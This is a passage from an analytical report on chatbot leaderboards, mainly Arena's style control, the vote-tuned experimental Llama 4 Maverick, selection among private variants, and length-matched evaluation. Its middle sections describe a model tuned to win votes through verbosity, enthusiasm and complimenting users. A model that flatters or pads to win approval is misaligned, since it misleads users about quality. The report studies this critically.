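The length coefficient is close to the value from eight months earlier, 0.249, although the leading models had changed since. The coefficients for positive tones are larger when the regression leaves out length and formatting, which suggests that cheerful answers also tended to be longer or more heavily formatted.

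Emoji had almost no effect once the regression included tone. They may still win votes, because they can make the labeling model label an answer as more cheerful. LMArena's example of a very positive answer contains six emoji. LMArena doesn't report a regression with emoji but without tone, so the table can't show how much of the appeal of a cheerful tone comes from emoji.

LMArena (now called Arena) also reports how often answers in one tone beat answers in another, without adjusting for anything else. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative, including very negative answers, which beat them 54% of the time. Arena attributes that result to users who ask the chatbot to insult them.

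The 64% figure probably overstates the effect of tone. A 64% win rate is equivalent to a lead of about 98 Arena points, and the coefficients imply a much smaller effect, though its size depends on how common each tone is. If 10% of answers were very positive and 40% neutral (made-up shares), and LMArena scaled each tone to unit variance, changing an answer from neutral to very positive would add about 18 points. That would raise the win rate in an even match from 50% to about 53%. Most of the 98-point lead would then come from other differences between cheerful answers and neutral ones, such as their length and the models that write them.

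Tone can also be hard to separate from correctness, and LMArena acknowledges that positive tone and answer quality may be correlated. Its example of an answer with a negative tone responds to a puzzle about a girl named Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The answer lectures the user about the wording and concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter who rejected it could have been objecting to the tone or the arithmetic.

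When the regression controlled for style, tone and emoji, xAI's Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Controlling for only the older style features had also lowered Grok-3's rank. An undated copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face lists a preview version joint first without style control and third with it. LMArena said it would soon add the tone adjustment to all categories, but it is unclear whether the current default ranking includes it.

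### From optional setting to default

Style control probably became the default around the middle of 2025. LMArena described it as a feature of the site when the site relaunched in May. A copy of the leaderboard dated 12 June still lists models by unadjusted score, with style-controlled ranks in a separate column. That copy appears in *Model Leaderboard* (2025) by Cherry Studio, which makes an AI desktop application, and it may not have followed the site's own default.

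Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) states that on 26 August 2025 the company set its new leaderboard for search-based answers to "ordinary Bradley-Terry", which doesn't adjust for style, because style seemed to work differently there. This exception suggests that style control was already the default elsewhere. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company has logged all methodology changes since July 2025. The entries for that summer in LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) don't mention a switch to style control as the default, so it probably happened before the log began.

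*Text style control is out of sync*, a June 2026 exchange with andreferretti, concerned a model in the top ten on Arena's website but missing from its public file of style-controlled rankings. Arena's staff updated the file, which suggests that the website and the file are meant to show the same ranking.

Several other changes make today's ranks hard to compare with those of 2024:

- In July 2025 LMArena began giving less weight to frequent match-ups, so that models with many votes wouldn't dominate the results. This widened the confidence intervals. It also strengthened its filters against repeated prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, and against attempts to reveal a model's identity, which removed less than 4%.
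- LMArena later replaced the optimistic rank with a unique rank based on the score alone, plus a range showing the best and worst ranks consistent with the confidence intervals.
- In May 2026 Arena started counting votes from conversations that begin with a single model and then turn into an anonymous comparison. These voters favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

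The two new terms use the same technique as style control, but for biases unrelated to how an answer is written. LMArena has also published the code that runs its leaderboards in a package called Arena-Rank. The package includes an example of the style-controlled calculation, so researchers can try other features.

### The ranking in late 2026

On 22 November 2026, the default text ranking from Arena (2026) covered 427 models and more than 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527 points), Gemini 4 Argon (1,520) and Gemini 4 Neon (1,512) held the first three places, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder (1,512) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (1,507). No OpenAI model was in the top 15, although GPT-6 Astra had been on the leaderboard since September. OpenAI's recent cuts to the length of its models' answers and their use of bullets do not obviously explain this, because style control is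 designed to compensate for such changes.

Later rankings of the older models provide a rough check on the changes of August 2024. In November 2026, Claude 3 Opus ranked 268th, GPT-4o mini 277th and Grok-2 mini 287th. This was the same order as in the first style-controlled ranking, even though both small models had originally ranked ten places above Opus. The early reversal therefore did not happen just because Grok-2 mini was new and had few votes.

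The adjustment for tone and style narrowed the gap between Grok-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, but Grok-3 is still well ahead in the current default ranking. Grok-3 was 158th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 207th, or 189th with its reasoning mode on.

Arena's main ranking page doesn't show how far the style-controlled ranks differ from the unadjusted ones. Arena's public dataset includes the full history of both text rankings, so researchers can calculate the gap for any date. In Cherry Studio's June 2025 copy of the rankings, the top two models, both from Google, kept their places under style control. Four models had shared third place without it. Of these, one OpenAI model rose to second and another fell to fourth, while a third Google model fell to sixth and an xAI model fell to eighth.

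Those four models were only eight points apart before the adjustment, so small differences in style could reorder them. The top of the November 2026 ranking is also close, with 34 points between first place and 15th. If the 2025 coefficient still holds, making a model's answers longer by a third of a standard deviation would add about 14 points to its unadjusted score. If the other scores stayed the same, that would raise a model from 12th place to a tie for third.

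## What did the Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick show?

The Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick showed that a developer can tune a model for human votes and have it rank far above the version it releases to the public. The Arena version's answers were longer, more formatted and more effusive than the released version's in almost every comparison. It is unclear how much of the Arena version's lead came from style, because Meta has said little about how it tuned the model and outsiders can no longer test it. The released version was much plainer, so the case is weak evidence that developers tune their ordinary releases the same way.

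### From second place to 32nd

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run. The announcement claimed the best ratio of performance to cost in its class and cited a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* reported the ranking, then added a correction because he had missed that the score belonged to "an experimental chat version". Meta had presented the low cost of the released model alongside the score of a different one. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta labelled the tested model as optimized for conversation.

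According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, several testers found that Maverick performed differently on the Arena than on other platforms, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. A difference in system prompts therefore probably doesn't explain the gap. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* adds that the released version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that users had seen in Arena battles.

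On 8 April the Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and promised to add the released version to the leaderboard. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also said that Meta's interpretation of their policy didn't match what they expected from developers, and that they were updating the policy to prevent such confusion. The old policy hadn't explicitly forbidden the entry, according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Meta replied that it had been experimenting with custom versions, and Neowin reports that an executive denied manipulating benchmark scores.

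The released version then ranked below rivals that were months old. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes an X post from 11 April that put it in 32nd place. Its score is usually given as about 1,273, which is 144 points below the experimental version's. On the Arena's scale, that gap means odds of 10^(144/400), or about 2.3 to 1, so the experimental version should win about 70% of direct votes between the two.

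That figure is a prediction from the formula, not a count of votes. The scores also come from different dates, and a new model's score can shift as votes come in. Still, an error of 20 points in either direction would only move the prediction to 67% or 72%.

### How the answers differed

The published battles allowed the two versions to be compared even after the experimental one had become unavailable. For *Feedback Forensics* (2025), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues gave the released version the same prompts and paired each new answer with the experimental version's. For each of 40 traits, an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then decided which answer in a pair showed the trait more, or that the trait didn't apply.

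The researchers summarize the results with a measure called strength, which runs from −1 to 1. As they calculate it, it works out to a simple difference:

strength = share of pairs where the experimental version showed more of the trait − share where the released version did

A strength of 0.97 for verbosity therefore means that the experimental version gave the more verbose answer in at least 97% of pairs.

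Findeis and colleagues also measured which traits voters favored in 10,000 English Arena conversations from the summer of 2024. The last column of the table covers the votes where the trait applied and the voter chose a winner. It gives the percentage of those votes won by the answer with more of the trait, minus the percentage it lost. For example, +16 means that answers with more of the trait won 58% of the votes and lost 42%.

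| Trait | Strength in experimental version | Margin in 2024 votes |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | +16 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 | +13 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 | +17 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 | +2 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 | −3 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.92 | +13 |
| Friendlier | 0.92 | +6 |
| Expresses more emotion | 0.87 | +15 |
| More casual language | 0.83 | +20 |
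| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 | +27 |
| More formal language | −0.37 | +6 |
| More concise | −0.75 | −20 |

The experimental version mostly differed from the released one in ways that Arena voters had already tended to reward. We would expect this from a model tuned on such votes, though a developer who just wanted a chatty model might have produced something similar. The clearest exception is following the requested format, which voters strongly favoured where it applied but which the experimental version did less well. This is one of the few signs in the data that the tuning may have reduced quality.

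The strength figures measure how consistently the versions differed, but not by how much. A model whose answers were always 5% longer would get the same verbosity score as one whose answers were always three times as long. Emoji use isn't among the ten traits on which the experimental version most exceeded the released one, so its strength was at most 0.83. Many of the experimental version's answers may have had no more emoji than the released version's, even though users found its emoji use striking.

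The study can't show which version was more accurate, because its LLM judge was much less reliable on correctness than on verbosity. The judge agreed with labels from two of the researchers 95% of the time on which answer was more verbose, but only 64% of the time on which was more factually correct.

### How much of the lead was style

With style control, the experimental version ranked fifth instead of second, so length and formatting explain part of its lead over other top models. The change in rank doesn't show how much of the 144-point gap between the two Mavericks is due to length and formatting. It depends on how the experimental version's style compared with that of its closest rivals, which may also have written long, formatted answers.

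Suppose style control lowers the experimental version's score by 80 points, its closest rivals' scores by 60 and the released version's score by 10. The experimental version loses only 20 points relative to its rivals, which might drop it three places, but its lead over the released version shrinks by 70 points, from 144 to 74. These deductions are made up, and the real effect could be larger or smaller. Measuring it would require style-controlled scores for both versions from the same date.

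The average effects of style on Arena votes suggest that style could explain the whole 144-point gap only if the experimental version's answers were much longer than the released version's. With the coefficients from April 2025, an answer that is one standard deviation higher on length and on all three kinds of formatting gains about 52 points. Changing its tone from neutral to very positive adds perhaps 18 more, on the assumptions used in the previous section. Even with those 18 points, the experimental version's answers would have to exceed the released version's by about 2.4 standard deviations on all four features, which would make them nearly three times as long on the hypothetical scale used earlier.

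The Arena's later adjustment for tone and emoji also lowered the experimental version's rank. But the Arena applied it together with the older style controls, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

The tone adjustment may also be too weak for such an unusual model. Its scale ends at "very positive", so a gushing answer counts the same as a warm one. The adjustment has no separate terms for compliments or casual language, both of which tended to appear in winning answers in 2024. An adjusted score could still include credit for these habits.

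The rest of the lead may come from better content. A model tuned for conversation might explain things more fully or understand casual questions better, and voters could reasonably prefer it for that. Outsiders can't test this because they can't give the experimental version tasks with known answers. The case meets one condition for overoptimization fairly well, since a version with more of the suspect features scored much higher on the proxy, but it provides almost no independent evidence about quality.

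### Choosing from 27 private variants

Meta had also been testing many other models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* was written mostly by researchers at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They began investigating after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. The Arena's operators then told them that some developers were testing several variants privately. They collected battles from January to March 2025, asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed 27 private variants to Meta and ten to Google. Another 16 Meta variants on the Arena's leaderboard for image tasks brought the company's total to 43.

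These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its developer. The period also covered the weeks before the Llama 4 release, when Meta had an unusual amount to test.

Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the result, even if the variants are equally good. Each score includes some luck, and the highest of several was probably raised by luck. Suppose the scores are normally distributed around a mean with a standard deviation of 25 points. The expected best score is then 14 points above the mean with two variants, 38 points with ten, and 50 points with 27.

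*The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulates this effect but gives inconsistent figures. Its summary of the results reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the detailed account reports a gain of about 50 from 20.

The researchers' tests on the real Arena are more informative. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also entered two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, and these scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The uncertainty intervals overlapped in both tests, so the second gap may also be partly luck.

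The 17-point gap between identical models in these tests is due to chance and would tend to disappear if the Arena rescored the winner with new votes. A gap between different versions may persist, because voters may actually prefer one of them. A developer who picks that version is optimizing for votes, even without training on them.

The Arena's operators called this account misleading in a reply quoted in a press report, which Nexa, a research centre in Turin, circulated on its mailing list. They said they publish only the score of the model that a developer releases, so a developer can't just report its highest test score. If they calculate that score from new votes, this policy addresses the concern about luck, but a developer can still release whichever variant voters liked best. In Maverick's case, the published score also belonged to a different model from the one released.

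Picking the best of 27 variants probably didn't produce Maverick's 144-point gap by itself. If the released version had been typical of those variants, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 72 points for the best one to have an expected lead of 144. That is almost twice the gap between Cohere's two different versions. Meta's variants may have differed more than Cohere's, but the consistent differences in tone and length between the Arena and released versions also suggest deliberate tuning.

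Developers can also train on data from the Arena. To test how much this helps, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They then used GPT-4o to compare the three models' answers to the Arena-Hard questions with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
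|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. The researchers take this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. The results fit this interpretation, but MMLU is a poor test of whether a chat model's answers have become more useful. The training may have taught the model to handle the kinds of request that Arena users make, or to write in a style that GPT-4o rates highly. Comparing how accurately the model answers new Arena questions with and without this training would better distinguish these possibilities.

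Some of the benefit may also come from repeated prompts. In the traffic Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. A developer with more models in the Arena sees more of these prompts. The researchers recommended setting a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per developer, and permanently publishing every variant's score.

### Other companies and ordinary releases

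The Maverick case shows that a developer can successfully target Arena votes, but Meta's use of two versions is a reason not to generalize from it. If Meta had tuned its ordinary release just as hard for votes, it would not have needed a separate chat version to reach second place. On YapBench, the released version also padded short answers only slightly more than Llama 3.3 did.

The evidence that other companies selected models for the Arena is weaker. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to a new version of GPT-4o on 20 November and regained it with another Gemini model a day later. The researchers argue that Google must have been testing several variants at once, since developing a new model takes much longer than a week. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that Google tuned its entries for style or that they differed from the models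 it offered to users.

If developers had generally tuned their releases the way Meta tuned its experimental version, we would expect later models to become wordier, more formatted and more effusive. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 Arena prompts to ten models from three companies and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each answer with GPT-4o's. In the table, a positive strength means the model showed more of the trait than GPT-4o. Differences of less than about 0.1 may be noise.

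| Model | Verbose | Bold and italics | Enthusiastic | Compliments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | −0.58 | −0.43 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.26 | −0.42 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
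| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

The three companies' models did not all move in that direction. OpenAI's became much terser and plainer after GPT-5 Chat. Claude models used more bold and italics over time, but their tone barely changed. Scores from a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, differed for some traits but showed the same large shift in OpenAI's use of bold and italics.

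Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest to the experimental Maverick's style. Its answers are longer and more flattering than GPT-4o's, and they use more bold text. It led the Arena when Maverick came second, and it fell from first to fourth in Scale AI's own ranking when Scale AI adjusted for style. Google may have tuned it to win votes, or chosen that style for other reasons. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, kept most of the bold text but complimented users no more often than GPT-4o did.

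## Does adjusting for style separate quality from presentation?

Adjusting for style would separate quality from presentation only if extra length and formatting added nothing to quality. When an answer is longer because it contains something useful, the adjustment also removes credit for the useful content. A style-adjusted ranking is therefore useful for showing how much a model's position depends on the chosen style features, but it doesn't measure quality. Showing people the same content in different styles would be a better test, but few researchers seem to have tried it with human voters.

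### Mediator or confounder?

The AlpacaEval and Arena corrections use similar arithmetic, but their designers describe length differently. Dubois and colleagues call it an "undesirable mediator", a step between the choice of model and the judge's verdict. The corrected win rate is therefore meant to describe a model whose answers match the baseline's length but are otherwise unchanged. This is hard to picture for real answers, because cutting a third of a proof changes more than its length. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation their method's assumption that people want to compare models at equal length.

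Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, writing that the adjusted score should better reflect a model's "intrinsic ability". The Arena's researchers call length a confounder, which is a variable that influences both the cause and the outcome. A hospital that admits older patients will have more deaths, for example, so a fair comparison of hospitals adjusts for age. But unlike a hospital, which doesn't determine how old its patients are, a chat model determines how long its answers are. The Arena also picks the two models before either has written anything, so the length of an answer can't influence which model writes it. Strictly speaking, length is therefore a mediator, one of the ways a model affects votes.

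Li and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Their choice makes sense if the goal is to measure the effect of an answer's substance rather than the effect of which model wrote it. If the companies with the most capable models also happen to prefer longer answers, substance and length will be correlated without either causing the other, and adjusting for length will correct for the voters' bias. But if the substance takes more words to express, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

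The same example is a problem for the mediator reading. To remove the effect of length, the regression needs an accurate estimate of how much length alone affects votes. The Arena randomizes which models compete, but not how long their answers are. If answers that show their working are longer and win more often, the regression will count votes won by showing the working as an effect of length, and will then deduct too much from wordy models.

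### One adjusted score, several possible merits

Suppose model A leads model B by 0.60 log-odds, which means it wins 65% of their battles. A's answers are one standard deviation longer, and the length coefficient is 0.25, about what LMSYS found. The adjusted lead is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, which corresponds to a 59% win rate.

Now suppose that 60% of the length effect comes from useful content. A should keep 0.15 of the 0.25 that the adjustment took away, so it deserves a lead of 0.50, or a 62% win rate. In general,

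deserved lead = raw lead − (1 − u) × coefficient × difference in length

where u is the share of the length effect that comes from useful content. Votes and word counts can't tell us u. A third model might have the same votes and the same lengths as A but write nothing except padding in its extra text. It would deserve a lead of only 0.35, yet it would have the same raw score as A and the same adjusted score.

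The deserved lead can fall outside the range between the adjusted and raw leads. If voters enjoy padding that wastes readers' time, u is negative and A deserves a lead of less than 0.35. If voters undervalue a detail that readers need, such as a safety warning, u can be greater than 1, in which case A deserves a lead of more than 0.60.

### Three versions of one ranking

The French government's arena, compar:IA, shows how much the result depends on the choice of features. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes. They left out ties and measured only the text on screen when the user voted. Zilinskas works at compar:IA, whose leaderboard controls for style by default.

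They fitted the Bradley–Terry regression with each formatting feature separately, then with all five together, and then with length and seven measures of language added. The table gives the percentage change in the odds of winning when an answer is one standard deviation higher on a feature. Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words within a moving 50-word window, which barely depends on the answer's length.

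| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes and limits extreme values, but these differences don't explain the drop for bold text. On the same votes, the figure for bold text still fell from 20.4% to 11.0% when the researchers added length and language. As in LMSYS's results, the estimate for each feature includes effects of related features that the regression leaves out.

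Zilinskas and colleagues found that length had the largest coefficient when they added it to formatting alone, which fits LMSYS's finding that length mattered far more than formatting. The coefficient for length became small only when they added the language measures. One of these is the share of distinct words in the whole answer, which falls as an answer gets longer because common words recur, so it takes over some of the effect of length. The two studies' coefficients aren't directly comparable, because the French study uses plain differences in counts and LMSYS uses ratios.

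The ranking also depended heavily on which features were adjusted for. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. With length and language added, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places from their unadjusted ranks. compar:IA's live leaderboard used a different set of votes, and in July 2026 turning on its style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

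Zilinskas and colleagues warn against counting that jump as a success for style control just because one already thought GPT-5.3 was the best model. They instead compare the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.717 with Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. The correlation fell to 0.703 with formatting controlled and to 0.635 with the full set of controls. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though each change was small enough to be due to chance.

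If style control mainly removed the effect of presentation, we would expect the adjusted ranking to match these benchmarks better. The results don't show a better match, but this is only weak evidence that style control does something else. Several comparisons covered only 10 to 17 models, and most of the benchmarks test mathematics, science or programming, which are only some of the things people ask about. GPT-5.3 wasn't among the 38 models, so the comparison can't show whether its jump was justified.

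Zilinskas and colleagues also found that models with higher unadjusted ratings tended to use more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60. Voters may be overrating formatted answers, or better models may organize their answers better. They conclude that their data can't show how much each explanation contributes, and recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

### Where else the adjustment can go wrong

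The style coefficients come largely from differences among answers by the same model, because each model's score absorbs the effect of its usual style. An answer may be unusually short because the model refused the request or misunderstood it, and voters may reject it for that reason. The regression still applies the resulting coefficient to models that write long answers regardless of the question.

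In the French data, an extra standard deviation of bold text raised the odds of winning by 29.1% when Zilinskas and colleagues left the models' scores out of the full regression, and by 11.0% when they included them. Much of the overall pattern therefore came from lasting differences between models. The regression doesn't show whether voters like the models that use more bold text because of the bold text or for some other reason.

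A single coefficient also applies to every kind of prompt. In the French study, an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but by only 6.3% among longer ones. The increase for bold text ranged from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government, though the smaller subjects have wide margins of error. It was 30.1% when users voted after one exchange and 7.4% when they voted later. People may rely less on formatting once they have seen more of a model's work, but users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

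Voters also differ in how they respond to length. If length adds 0.6 to the log-odds for half of the voters and subtracts 0.1 for the other half, the average effect is about 0.25. A wordy model has already lost some votes from the people who prefer short answers. The adjustment then deducts another 0.25, which moves the model's score even further from what those people would choose.

It is unclear how much voters really disagree. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. On average, the users' rankings correlated with the overall ranking at 0.43 under Elo, the running score used in chess, and at only 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers see this as strong evidence that people prefer different models. But with about 20 models, a user who votes 25 times sees each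 model only two or three times on average. A ranking based on so few votes would be mostly noise even if everyone had the same tastes. The two methods also gave very different correlations for the same votes, which again suggests noise.

Any style feature that the regression omits still affects the model's score. Vocabulary variety had the largest positive coefficient in the full French regression, but neither the Arena nor Scale AI lists it among its style features. Whether it belongs there is debatable, since a varied vocabulary may be a matter of style, or the answer may use more technical terms to cover the subject more precisely. The adjusted ranking therefore depends on what analysts choose to count as presentation before they fit the regression.

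The Arena measures only differences between models, which is its most serious limit for judging whether chat models have drifted over time. If every company made its answers 30% longer, the increase would cancel out because the Arena's length feature is relative. If voters still chose the same winners, the raw and adjusted rankings would also stay the same, even if every model had become more tiresome to read. The Arena could detect the change only through battles with older models that had kept their old style. AlpacaEval is better suited to detecting it because it compares every model with the same stored answers.

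### Comparing answers of equal length

Another way to control for length is to compare answers that are already about equally long. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, built a test of this kind after arguing that LLM judges favour long answers mainly because they contain more information. They treat quality, as the judge perceives it, as the sum of two parts:

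quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer, which the researchers estimate with a measure of entropy.

To test the idea, GPT-4 was given various instructions, and a GPT-4 judge compared the resulting answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. Answers repeated three times were longer but contained no extra information, and they won fewer than half of their comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also did badly, while those that covered the relevant points in more detail did well. The judge evidently wasn't just rewarding length. But information mass is measured by entropy, which doesn't measure whether information is true or useful, so an invented fact can add as much to it as a real one.

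Hu and colleagues built a length-matched test, AdapAlpaca, by having GPT-4 write five sets of reference answers to AlpacaEval's questions, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words. AdapAlpaca compares each tested answer with a reference in the same length range. The researchers also asked 25 technology workers with expertise in language models to judge the answers. The table gives win rates for GPT-4 under three instructions, the third of which asks for detail that is also relevant and logical.

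| Instruction | People, usual baseline | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, matched lengths | GPT-4 judge, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Length-controlled AlpacaEval differs from people's judgments at matched lengths by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is unreliable because the first two columns of figures, which compare it with people's judgments without matching lengths, differ by up to 24 points. That comparison is unfair because the regression isn't designed to predict how people judge answers of different lengths.

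The regression attributed all of the third instruction's benefit to length, but people still preferred the answers it produced 59% of the time when the reference was about equally long. The correction therefore seems to have removed some real improvement. This is uncertain because GPT-4 wrote the reference answers to fit a word range, so it may have padded or cut some of them, making them easier to beat. Its win rate against the usual baseline fell from 71.2% when it had to write 600–800 words to 67.0% when it had to write 800–1,000.

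Like the regression, matching lengths also gives a model no credit for brevity. If a model needs only 150 words where others use 500, its answer is compared with another short one.

Hu and colleagues also used their test to check how much DPO's benefits depend on length. They compared three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after DPO. DPO made the average answer about 80 words longer.

| Model size | Gain in win rate, usual baseline | Gain in win rate, matched lengths |
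|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between 68% and 84% of the gain in percentage points remained at matched lengths. This somewhat overstates how much remained, because the models started from higher win rates in the matched test, where the same improvement in log-odds adds more percentage points. On the log-odds scale, between 53% and 67% of the gain remained. On both scales, DPO seems to have improved responses beyond making them longer, at least as judged by GPT-4. This is a better result for preference training than Singhal and colleagues found with older models, where a reward for length alone did about as well as a learned one.

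Researchers can also add a measure of content to the regression. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) includes length and unique content, which it estimates as the share of one answer's meaning that the other answer doesn't cover. The length coefficient then shows how preference varies with length among answers with similar amounts of unique content, so it comes closer to measuring the appeal of padding. But errors and irrelevant facts also count as unique content, so this method still can't identify which content is useful.

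### What a rival leaderboard adds

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown competes with the Arena, so the company has an interest in showing that its ranking reflects capability better than the alternatives. Its voters are also a different group, as about 89% have a college degree and roughly 60% have voted on three or fewer comparisons. Even so, some of its results agree with those from the French platform compar:IA. Controlling for style moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth at Scale AI, and from fifth to 12th on compar:IA's live leaderboard. Both groups of voters apparently favoured something related to the model's style, but we can't tell from this agreement whether it deserved to lose those places.

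Scale AI's control for loading time shows how adjusting for a superficial feature can also remove quality. Voters tended to favour slower models, which may have written better answers because they spent longer reasoning. If so, controlling for loading time penalizes those models for their better answers.

When Scale AI controlled only for loading time, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from joint second to seventh, while the version without it fell only to fourth. In direct comparisons between Claude models with and without extended thinking, it helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones. Some of the thinking version's fall may therefore be due to the adjustment penalizing better answers, although most users' prompts were not difficult.

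The case for controlling for formatting is stronger with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, because researchers know that something other than the models' ability produced the difference in style. The models' API often returned answers without Markdown, and Scale AI showed users this raw text without asking the models to format it. These models probably lost some votes because of how Scale AI ran the comparison, and adjusting for Markdown helps to compensate.

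### Testing style with the content held fixed

An experiment could hold content fixed and vary only the style. Researchers would rewrite one answer as plain paragraphs, as bullets under headers, and in a warmer tone. Someone else would check that no version had gained or lost a claim. Voters would then see two versions in random order without knowing the purpose of the experiment. Because the content is the same, any consistent preference must come from the presentation.

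Length needs a more complicated design because an answer can't be made longer without adding something to it. Researchers could write two longer versions of the same short answer, one with filler and one with the same number of words of useful detail. Voters would be rewarding length itself if both versions gained equally over the short answer, and content if only the detailed version gained. To estimate u for a real model, researchers would also need to know how much of its extra text was filler.

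Adjusting for style doesn't fully separate quality from presentation, because good presentation can be part of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which cues such as headings and emphasis improved learning on average. Voters who prefer the bulleted version of an otherwise identical answer may like how it looks or find it easier to use. Distinguishing these reasons requires testing what readers understand or can do afterwards.

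The experiment would need few votes by an arena's standards. If people chose one style 53% of the time, about 2,200 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level, and the Arena has collected millions. In 2024, Li and colleagues wrote that they looked forward to running randomized trials of length and formatting, but it is unclear whether they did. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues still recommended that arenas run such experiments. They predict that if formatting helps voters find the important points, adding or removing it should change more votes after one exchange than later in a conversation.

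Researchers have mostly tried this approach on LLM judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a benchmark with 500 examples for each bias, in which features such as formatting, flattery and citations are changed while trying to preserve quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested how much style contributes to judges' preference for their own answers. Changing the answers' style while keeping their meaning reduced the measured preference from 18.7% to 7.2% for the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, and from 8.4% to 5.9% for a small Qwen model. Style accounted for part of the preference, but the rest may have come from content. Human voters may react differently from LLM judges.

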